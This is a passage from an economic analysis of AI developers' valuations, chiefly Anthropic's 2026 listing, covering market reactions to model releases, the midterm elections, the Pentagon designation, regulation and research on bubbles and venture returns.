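Accounts like these also affect the value of OpenAI, which has published none. The multiple is proportional to the cash margin, so if Anthropic's figures convinced investors that a mature AI developer would keep 27.5% of its revenue instead of 32.5%, OpenAI's value on the same sales forecast would fall by 15%, from $1.265 trillion to $1.07 trillion.

Whether OpenAI's valuation should fall or rise depends on why Anthropic's margin fell. If the cause was expensive short-term computing, OpenAI may face the same cost. Price cuts would suggest that competition is reducing both companies' margins. But if Anthropic's growth slowed because its customers moved to OpenAI, as Mowshowitz's account of the quarter suggests, the same results are good news for OpenAI. An investor who reads only the headline margin cannot tell these cases apart.

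Disclosure can change a price even when the facts disclosed are neutral, because it removes a risk. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026) scored its governance at 8.0 but thought the score could end anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, depending on who controlled the company. PitchBook also expected buyers to keep demanding a higher return unless Anthropic explained how it would avoid depending on too few suppliers after 2029.

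### Model releases and interest rates

Event studies of model releases mostly measure the value of companies other than the developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private throughout the period studied, and Google's AI research is only one part of Alphabet. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranks listed companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use. It measures that growth from 380 trillion tokens (the units of text that models process) that passed through OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to hundreds of models.

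In a five-day window around major releases by the leading developers, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on share returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. About half of the original gap therefore came from the kind of shares involved rather than the release. Shares in the exposed companies also did better in weeks without a major release, by 0.34% a week, which suggests that investors revise their views of AI gradually.

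*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how US government bond yields move around AI model releases. A share price can change because expected cash changes or because the discount rate does, whereas a government bond pays a fixed sum, so its price reflects only changes in the discount rate. The sample, extended in July 2026, covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before the release dates, possibly because outside experts often try models early.

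To check whether chance could explain these changes, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and counted how often they produced changes as large. For a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, the probability of this was 3.9% after allowing for the many bonds they tested. For a window of 30 days it was 13.2%, above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

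Economists normally expect faster growth to raise interest rates, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations for the fall in yields, including a shift of wealth towards rich households that save more, but cannot choose between them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

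In the four-year calculation used earlier, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the discount rate raises an AI developer's value by about 1.5%, or $14 billion for a company valued at $965 billion. This assumes investors want the same extra return for risk as before. The effect is small compared with the usual swings in these companies' prices, but it applies to every company at once.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

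On 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, its largest one-day fall in 19 months. Investors feared that newly elected politicians would slow data centre construction. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres, most of which passed. According to *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026), analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2028.

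The day before, the Dow Jones index had risen 3%, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. NPR attributed the rally to relief that the result was clear, while Gioino mentioned hopes of steadier policy and an 8% fall in the price of oil. By early afternoon on 5 November, the Dow had lost 2.9%. Measuring from election day to that point would have shown almost no effect, while measuring only one of the two days would have shown a large positive or negative one.

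There was other news too. Weak results from technology companies had hurt chip shares, oil prices rose again, and the Nasdaq had already had several large falls since mid-October. Even so, the pattern of losses fits the explanation about data centres:

| Company | Business | Change on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | −17% |
| Nebius | Renting out AI servers | −15% |
| CoreWeave | Renting out AI servers | −10% |
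| Nvidia | Chips | −9% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | −7.4% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | −3.6% |
| Amazon, Alphabet | Cloud computing and other businesses | −2.2% each |

The chip makers, the server-rental companies and GE Vernova, which all depend on new data centres for growth, lost more than the index, while the large companies that already own many data centres lost less.

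Construction delays could limit how many customers Anthropic serves. If a capacity shortage pushed all its future cash flow back by a year, the company would be worth 10.7% less at a 12% discount rate. A 30% chance of that would lower its value by 3.2%, or about $48 billion at its $1.5 trillion offer price. On 10 November The Straits Times reported that some investors thought $1.5 trillion was at the high end of what they would pay, but they paid it eight days later. In between, ABC News reported, the Nasdaq fell about another 4% after Nvidia's chief executive resigned. The election therefore did not lower the price by much, or other news about Anthropic outweighed it.

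### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, confirmed that it had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security.

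Anthropic described the likely damage in two very different ways. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation did not affect the great majority of them because it applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of the department's contracts. A few days later the finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the designation could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. Only hundreds of millions of that came from work for the department, and the rest depended on how many other customers would avoid Anthropic to be safe.

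Both statements may be true, but a company has a reason to call the damage small when it wants to keep its customers, and large and hard to reverse when it wants a judge to act quickly.

Suppose the defence work was worth $500 million and the wider loss was $3 billion. In February, when yearly sales were running at $14 billion, those sums were 4% and 21% of revenue. They are 1% and 6% of the roughly $50 billion in revenue for the whole of 2026. If the loss were permanent and reduced the valuation by the same 1% to 6%, the May valuation would have been between $10 billion and $58 billion lower.

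Anthropic's valuation rose 2.5 times between February and May, but the designation could still have lowered it. If the designation reduced the May valuation by 6%, the valuation would otherwise have been about $1.03 trillion, or 2.7 times February's instead of 2.5. Nobody could have predicted the rise precisely enough to notice the difference. Investors who thought the dispute would ruin Anthropic could also stay out of the round, so their opinion had no effect on the price.

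OpenAI is a poor comparison for Anthropic in this case, even though the two companies sell similar products in the same market, because OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just as Anthropic lost the work. The dispute also brought Anthropic publicity, and at the end of February Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Consumers may have replaced part of the revenue that Anthropic lost because of the designation.

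In August a federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech. But in September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic was private on both dates, so it had no daily share price that could be used to measure either ruling's effect. A decision from the full court would come while the shares are trading, though traders will have guessed at the outcome beforehand.

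In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's two most capable models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers to comply. Anthropic brought them back after the department lifted the restrictions. By then the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic told investors about all of this in its prospectus, warning that it might suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" and that the government could act in the same way again (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Customers might also delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts, even if Anthropic won in court (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The prospectus gave no figure for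 these losses.

### Rules that help the companies they bind

New regulation can raise the value of the companies that have to follow it, though investors usually treat it as bad news. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out.

Suppose a new law required every AI developer to spend $100 million a year on safety tests and reports. Anthropic, whose sales were running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter, would spend about 0.15% of its revenue. The cost would equal Larch's entire 2025 revenue, and Larch would have to close or sell itself. If the loss of such competitors let Anthropic raise its cash margin by one percentage point, it would gain $680 million a year, almost seven times its cost of complying.

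European privacy law provides some evidence that regulation can favor large suppliers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The sites cut the number of outside technology companies they used by about 15%, and the market for those services became about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Website owners apparently decided a large supplier was the safer choice.

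The market's reaction to the midterm elections is weaker evidence. Gioino reported that some of the biggest technology companies rose on 4 November, while companies that supply data centres fell. The next day Amazon and Alphabet fell much less than CoreWeave and Nebius. If permits become hard to get, existing data centres become more valuable, and small operators that need new sites and loans suffer first. But Amazon and Alphabet also have large businesses that depend little on new data centres, so their shares might have held up just as well even if rules gave them no protection.

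There are good reasons to doubt that AI rules will protect the large developers in the same way. Legislators often exempt small companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they would not apply to Larch. Rules in one country may also not bind foreign competitors, and customers can still download open Chinese models. Limits on data centres would hurt Anthropic directly, because much of the capacity it has promised to pay for has not been built yet.

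The effect also depends on how many companies a rule covers. The Pentagon's designation applied to Anthropic alone, so rivals could pick up the business it lost. A rule that covers every developer leaves their relative positions the same and may let all of them pass the cost on to customers.

### Safety incidents and voluntary pauses

The effect of a slowdown on a developer's share price also depends on whether its rivals slow down. Suppose Larch stops training for a year, which saves $80 million but delays everything in its forecast by a year. If all its rivals stop too, a share is worth $8.77 instead of $10. If Larch stops alone and loses a quarter of its cash flow from then on, a share is worth $6.25.

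In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will slow the development of its most advanced models only if the whole industry does. It also expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use its own models to speed up its research.

A pause that every company joins can still be worth its cost to shareholders if it makes a disaster less likely. In the four-year calculation, a 1% chance every year of an accident that leaves shareholders with nothing lowers a developer's value by about 15%, because the risk applies to every future year. A safety rule that halves this risk but costs 1% of revenue would raise the value by about 5%, assuming a cash margin of 32.5%.

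Nobody knows the real probability of a catastrophic AI accident, and shareholders have little reason to count the whole harm, because they can lose only what they invested while other people could lose far more. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. From society's point of view, share prices therefore give too little weight to safety, even when investors judge their own risk correctly.

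Smaller incidents can move customers from one company to another. Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal found in 1998 that after an airline crash, share prices tended to rise for rivals flying many of the same routes and fall for airlines with little overlap, as passengers became more nervous about flying in general. Similarly, after an AI incident, customers of the company responsible may switch to a rival, or businesses may become slower to trust any AI agent with their systems.

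There is little direct evidence from AI companies so far. Before Anthropic listed, it had disclosed several security incidents and a researcher had resigned publicly over safety, yet investors paid more than the top of its price range. The best evidence on interruptions comes from June, when Anthropic switched off its two leading models for all customers. Its run-rate revenue still rose by more than a third between May and the end of July. The short interruption evidently did not stop its growth, though sales might have grown faster without it. This does not show what would happen during a pause of many months, when customers could move their work to a competitor and stay there.

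## Whether prices follow expected profits or enthusiasm

People who defend AI valuations often say that prices follow expected profits. That can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' profit forecasts set the price | Forecasts that buyers made before the purchase justify what they paid | Buyers pay more than their own forecasts justify |
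| Prices change mainly because expected profits change | Forecasts and prices move together | Prices move a lot while forecasts stay the same |
| The expected profits arrive, on average | Highly priced companies later earn high profits | Buyers of highly priced shares earn poor returns |

If every buyer of Larch shares sincerely forecasts $160 million of free cash flow in 2030 and Larch earns nothing that year, expected profits still set the price, even though the forecast was wrong. Someone who calls AI shares a bubble may mean either that buyers ignore profits or that they are too optimistic about them.

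### Forecasts and prices of listed shares

Ricardo De la O and Sean Myers, in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations* (2021), compared share prices with survey forecasts for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Changes in expected growth explained at least 63% of the movement in the ratio of prices to earnings and at least 93% of the movement in the ratio of prices to dividends. Investors' expected returns hardly moved. Prices therefore rose and fell with expected profits, but high prices were often not followed by the faster growth that had been forecast.

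Forecasts may also follow prices. An analyst who sees a share price rise 50% may raise a forecast to keep up, and the two would then move together in survey data.

In *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?* (2002), Tuomo Vuolteenaho reached a similar result for individual companies without using surveys. For a typical US share, news about future cash flows varied more than twice as much as news about the return investors required.

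The jump of more than $500 billion in Anthropic's market value after 24 November doesn't fit this pattern well, because no new accounts explained it. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that on the day Anthropic listed, five analysts at firms outside the deal rated the shares a buy, with an average price target of about $116. Two weeks later the shares closed above $121. Buyers may have changed their forecasts that fast, but nobody has published a forecast that explains the rise.

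### The most optimistic buyers

Edward Miller argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) that optimists set a share's price when investors disagree and pessimists cannot bet against it. Pessimists in a stock market can borrow shares and sell them (short-selling), but in a private funding round they can only decline to invest.

Suppose 21 investors look at a later Larch round, and each has $20 million to invest. Their estimates of what a share is worth run from $5 to $15 in steps of 50 cents, so the average is $10. Larch wants $100 million and needs only five of them, so it can charge $13, the fifth-highest estimate. If the estimates instead run from $0 to $20 in steps of $1, Larch can charge $16, so greater disagreement raises the price even though the average estimate is still $10.

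Karl Diether, Christopher Malloy and Anna Scherbina tested Miller's argument on listed US shares in 2002. As it predicts, shares on which analysts' earnings forecasts differed most returned about 9.5 percentage points a year less than those on which they differed least. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson studied internet companies in *DotCom Mania* (2003) and found that their shares were hard to borrow. Once lock-ups ended and insiders could sell, the shares trailed comparable investments by as much as 33% over the long run. Anthropic's first lock-up ends on 15 December.

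Experienced investors know about this problem and can allow for it. Being among the five highest bidders means that sixteen others value the company less, so an investor has reason to bid below their own estimate. If all the investors in the first Larch example cut their bids by a quarter, the price would be $9.75, close to the average estimate. The company may also turn down the highest bidder in favour of a better-known investor.

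Anthropic's listing was a rough check on its May price, because it let in thousands of buyers who had no part in the private round, and they paid 41% more. Even before trading began, pessimists could bet against the company by selling perpetual futures, contracts that follow a price and have no end date. Dina reported that these implied a 25% gain over the offer price. But few people trade such contracts, and only a small part of the company's shares could be traded after the listing. The listing is therefore some evidence against Miller's argument in Anthropic's case, but it is not conclusive.

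### Money chasing deals

Prices also depend on how much money investors have to spend. Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner studied more than 4,000 venture investments from 1987 to 1995 in *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000). When the money flowing into venture funds doubled, the valuations of new investments rose by 7% to 21%, after allowing for changes in listed share prices. Companies funded at the higher prices were no more likely to succeed. This is direct evidence against the claim that expected profits explain most price changes, at least in private markets, although investors could have expected more success and been wrong.

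In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf followed thousands of US start-ups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2004. Those funded when investors were making many deals went bankrupt more often. But the ones in this group that went public were worth more on the day they listed and held more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

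Higher failure rates do not prove that investors overpaid. A company with a 20% chance of being worth $500 million and one with a 10% chance of being worth $1 billion are both worth $100 million on average, before discounting. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that investors will take the riskier bet when they are confident that others will pay for the next stage. A laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which will need more money, is easiest to fund when that confidence is high. If investors lose that confidence, the laboratory may close even if its research is going as planned.

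### Missing out and selling on

Fund managers have a reason to pay more for a company than they estimate it is worth. If they lose money on a company that all their rivals also bought, they can blame the market, but if they refuse to buy and the price rises tenfold, they have to explain the decision to clients.

Part of that fear is reasonable, because a few winners supply most of a venture fund's profits. A fund that invests $10 million in a company that fails loses $10 million, but if it passes on a company that would have returned fifty times the investment, it misses $490 million of profit. If we ignore how long the returns take to arrive, an investment with that potential payoff is worth making whenever the chance of success is above 2%.

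The same defence fails for the largest rounds. A buyer at Anthropic's $965 billion valuation could make fifty times the money only if the company grew to be worth about $48 trillion. Buyers at that price had to expect much smaller gains with much higher odds, and by staying out they would have given up only an ordinary return.

Buyers may also be counting on selling to someone more enthusiastic. Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that an investor can sensibly pay more for a share than it would be worth to them if they had to keep it, because they may be able to sell it later to someone more optimistic. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), by Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, found that hedge funds did something like this in the dot-com years, holding large amounts of technology shares and selling many of them before each one fell.

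Buying shares to resell at a higher price is a weaker motive in most private funding rounds, because a holder may wait years to sell and is exposed to the company's results in the meantime. Anthropic's May round was an exception, because buyers could expect a listing within months.

### How highly priced companies have done after listing

Jay Ritter's *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991) followed 1,526 US companies that listed between 1975 and 1984. An investor who bought at the first day's closing price and held for three years gained 34% on average, compared with 62% for listed companies of similar size in the same industries. Young companies and those that listed in the busiest years did worse than average.

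In *Are IPOs Really Underpriced?* (2004), Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Bhaskaran Swaminathan compared the offer prices of more than 2,000 companies that listed from 1980 to 1997 with what investors were paying for similar listed companies. The median new company was 14% to 50% more expensive, depending on how they chose the comparison. Shares in the most expensive companies rose more on the first day than the others, but earned lower returns over the following years. Analysts had forecast faster growth for these companies, but it did not happen.

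The poor average returns of newly listed companies are the best evidence that expected profits fail to arrive on average, but this evidence has limits. In a 1997 study, Alon Brav and Paul Gompers compared 934 venture-backed listings with about 3,400 others from 1972 to 1992. The venture-backed companies did not do significantly worse than the market. The poor returns came mainly from small companies with high prices relative to their accounting value, and older companies of that type did just as badly. Anthropic was venture-backed and is very large, so the average new listing is a weak guide to it.

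Individual cases vary widely. Facebook listed in 2012 at about $104 billion, or 28 times its previous year's revenue. Its shares lost half their value within four months but were worth twice their listing price after three years. The electric-truck maker Rivian had almost no revenue when it closed its first day of trading in November 2021 at about $100 a share. Three years later, its shares had lost roughly 90% of that value.

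The dot-com years are the usual comparison for AI. Internet shares gained more than 1,000% in the two years to February 2000, by Ofek and Richardson's count, and had lost all of that gain by the end of the year. Some companies that survived were still bad investments. Cisco, which sells network equipment, nearly quadrupled its yearly profit between 2000 and 2025, but its share price didn't pass its March 2000 peak until December 2025. Investors who bought at the peak were right that the internet would need far more equipment, but they paid too much for the shares.

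### What venture investments return

Most evidence on start-ups leaves out many of the failures. A private company gets a new price when it raises more money, lists or finds a buyer, and companies that are doing well do these things more often. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. Three list at five times what the fund paid, and seven close and return nothing. Data covering only the three listed companies would show a return of five times the investment, but the fund as a whole got back only 1.5 times what it put in.

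John Cochrane corrected for this in *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2005), using data on 16,613 funding rounds at 7,765 companies from 1987 to June 2000. The correction cut the average return from 698% a year to 59%. Most of that 59% came from a few very large gains, and the typical investment grew by only about 16% a year. Cochrane also found that the smallest Nasdaq shares had similarly high and erratic returns in those years, so venture investors did not clearly do better than people who bought tiny listed companies.

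Later data show how uneven the results are. Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, counted 21,640 financings from 2004 to 2013. About 65% returned less than investors had put in, and about 0.4% returned at least fifty times the investment.

Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Steven Kaplan found in 2014 that venture funds started in the 1990s beat the stock market, while those started in the 2000s lagged behind it. Funds that invested just before the dot-com crash, when money was plentiful, did poorly.

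Funding-round valuations can miss failures at AI companies. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of about $4 billion. Nine months later, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection did not raise a new round at a lower valuation, so a list of AI companies' valuations at each round would show no loss.

### What investors and central banks said in late 2026

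Reuters wrote that the second half of 2026 had brought "a reckoning for the AI boom", as investors asked whether returns would justify the spending and the cost of debt (The Straits Times, 10 November). Boris Vujčić, the vice-president of the European Central Bank, wrote in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations". The bank said cheaper models or trouble with financing could challenge those expectations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

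Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the bank also thought the wave of large IPOs could be a sign of exuberance late in a boom. Ritter's finding about busy years gives that some support. But companies also list when they need a lot of money for good projects.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned in November that investors might be paying for gains that come late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). He also credited AI investment with supporting the British economy. If all of Anthropic's cash arrived, but three years later than buyers expect, the company would be worth 29% less at a 12% discount rate.

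The case against a bubble rests on profits that companies have already earned. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) described the earnings growth of the companies driving the boom as exceptional. Those earnings have eased the pressure on valuations so far, though the IMF warned they might not last, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026).

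The price of large US companies relative to the earnings analysts expect fell over the past year because forecasts rose faster than prices, according to US Federal Reserve figures reported in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值* (樊, 2026). If enthusiasm alone were driving prices, this ratio would normally rise. However, it was still above its historical median, and the extra return that investors required for holding shares instead of bonds was near the bottom of its range.

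Strong earnings today are weaker evidence of future profits than they look, because of how accountants record spending on chips. When a cloud company buys $100 of Nvidia chips, Nvidia reports about $56 of profit at once. If the cloud company spreads the cost over five years, it records only $20 of expense in the first. The two companies' combined profits therefore rise by about $36 that year, ignoring the cloud company's taxes, before any customer has paid for an AI service. In each of the next four years, their combined profits are $20 lower unless revenue from the chips covers the expense. A spending boom therefore raises reported profits early, whether or not the spending pays off.

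Much of the money for that spending is now borrowed. The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of debt issued by companies for advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) gives the Bank of England's figure for AI debt as about $450 billion, and the two banks probably counted different kinds of borrowing. Unlike shareholders, who can wait for late profits, lenders have to be paid interest on time.

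Circular financing makes the demand behind these figures harder to judge. Vamvakidis and Wu reviewed 14 such deals since 2023, in which suppliers and their partners provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in return for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. The financing equals about two-thirds of the promised revenue, so part of any revenue forecast based on those contracts is the investors' own money.

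On 26 November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) linked recent market volatility to "repeated swings" in what investors expected AI companies to earn. The bank said valuations still looked high on some measures even after sharp falls, according to now財經's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險*. The bank's explanation fits the claim that prices move with expected profits, but it is evidence for that claim only if somebody measured the expectations separately, as De la O and Myers did. Observers often infer a change in expectations from the change in price, which makes the explanation impossible to disprove.

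Official warnings are also a poor guide to timing. In December 1996, Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The S&P 500 was at about 744. It peaked more than three years later, and its lowest close in the crash that followed was 777, in October 2002.

### Why the question resists a test

A price depends on profit forecasts for many years ahead and on a discount rate, and outsiders can observe neither. Anyone who tests whether a price is right must assume some correct rate of return, so a failed test may mean that the price or the assumed return was wrong. The economist Eugene Fama called this the joint hypothesis problem.

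Anthropic's shares closed at about $126 on 4 December, which values the company at roughly $2.27 trillion on 18 billion fully diluted shares. The table gives several forecasts that would each justify this price. They all start from annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion and use the same assumptions as before: a 12% discount rate, a 32.5% cash margin, and 3% growth once the fast growth ends.

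| Years of fast growth | Growth needed each year | Yearly revenue at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | $960 billion |
| 6 | 62% | $1.2 trillion |
| 8 | 47% | $1.5 trillion |

An investor whose forecast of 94% growth fails can justify the same price by forecasting 62% growth for six years instead. If the investor lowers the discount rate to 10%, four years of 79% growth would be enough. The investor can also cite Pástor and Veronesi's argument about uncertainty. These revisions can't continue indefinitely, because each longer period of growth ends with a larger company, and revenue of $1.5 trillion is already Damodaran's best case for 2036.

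Past booms do not settle the question either. *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, examined 40 US industries whose shares had at least doubled within two years. About half of them fell by 40% or more in the next two years, but the others did well enough to bring the average return across all 40 close to the market's. A steep rise makes a crash much more likely, but it does not show which industries will crash.

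### Results that would count against Anthropic's price

Quarterly results can still make a price much harder to defend if investors write down beforehand what they expect. The revenue paths all start from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. The first two assume four years of steady growth at the rate needed to justify each price, and the last assumes growth of 40% a year over the same period.

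| Quarter | Needed for $126 a share | Needed for the $83 offer price | Growth of 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2026 | $20.0 billion | $19.5 billion | $18.5 billion |
| First, 2027 | $23.6 billion | $22.4 billion | $20.1 billion |
| Second, 2027 | $27.9 billion | $25.8 billion | $21.8 billion |
| Third, 2027 | $32.9 billion | $29.7 billion | $23.7 billion |

On the slowest path, Anthropic would be worth about $616 billion, or $34 a share. Growth usually slows as a company gets larger, so a company that will average 94% growth over four years should be ahead of the first path early on. Only matching that path early on would be a mild warning.

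The fourth quarter will be a weak test because Anthropic's run-rate had already reached about $81 billion, or $6.75 billion a month, by the end of October. Even if monthly sales stayed flat for the rest of the quarter, they would total about $20 billion. By the third quarter of 2027, sales on the fastest growth path would be 39% above those on the slowest. If sales that quarter were near $24 billion, growth would have to speed up again or last into the mid-2030s to justify the December price.

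Where the growth comes from also matters. In June Rolfes estimated that Anthropic's existing customers increase their spending by 40% a year. At that rate, yearly growth of 94% would require new customers to bring in 54% of the previous year's revenue. If existing customers increased their spending by only 20%, new ones would have to bring in 74%. Rolfes wanted to see the growth in existing customers' spending without Amazon and Google, because their purchases may reflect their partnerships with Anthropic more than ordinary demand.

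Margins give a second test. Anthropic's computing cost was 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. The company blamed short-term contracts, which it expects to replace with cheaper long-term capacity. If the cost is still near 58 cents once that capacity is in use, the explanation was wrong. If pay, sales, equipment and taxes then took another 22 cents, the cash margin would be 20% instead of 32.5%, and Anthropic would be worth 38% less on the same sales.

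How the shares react to a bad year would help show whether buyers price them on expected profits, which is a separate question from whether those expectations were right. If revenue followed the slowest path and the shares fell by more than half, buyers would have been pricing expected profits all along but expecting too much. If the shares held steady, buyers would need to point to a new forecast that explains why. Analysts have begun publishing forecasts for Anthropic, so from 2027 outsiders can compare each change in price with the change in expected profits recorded at the time.
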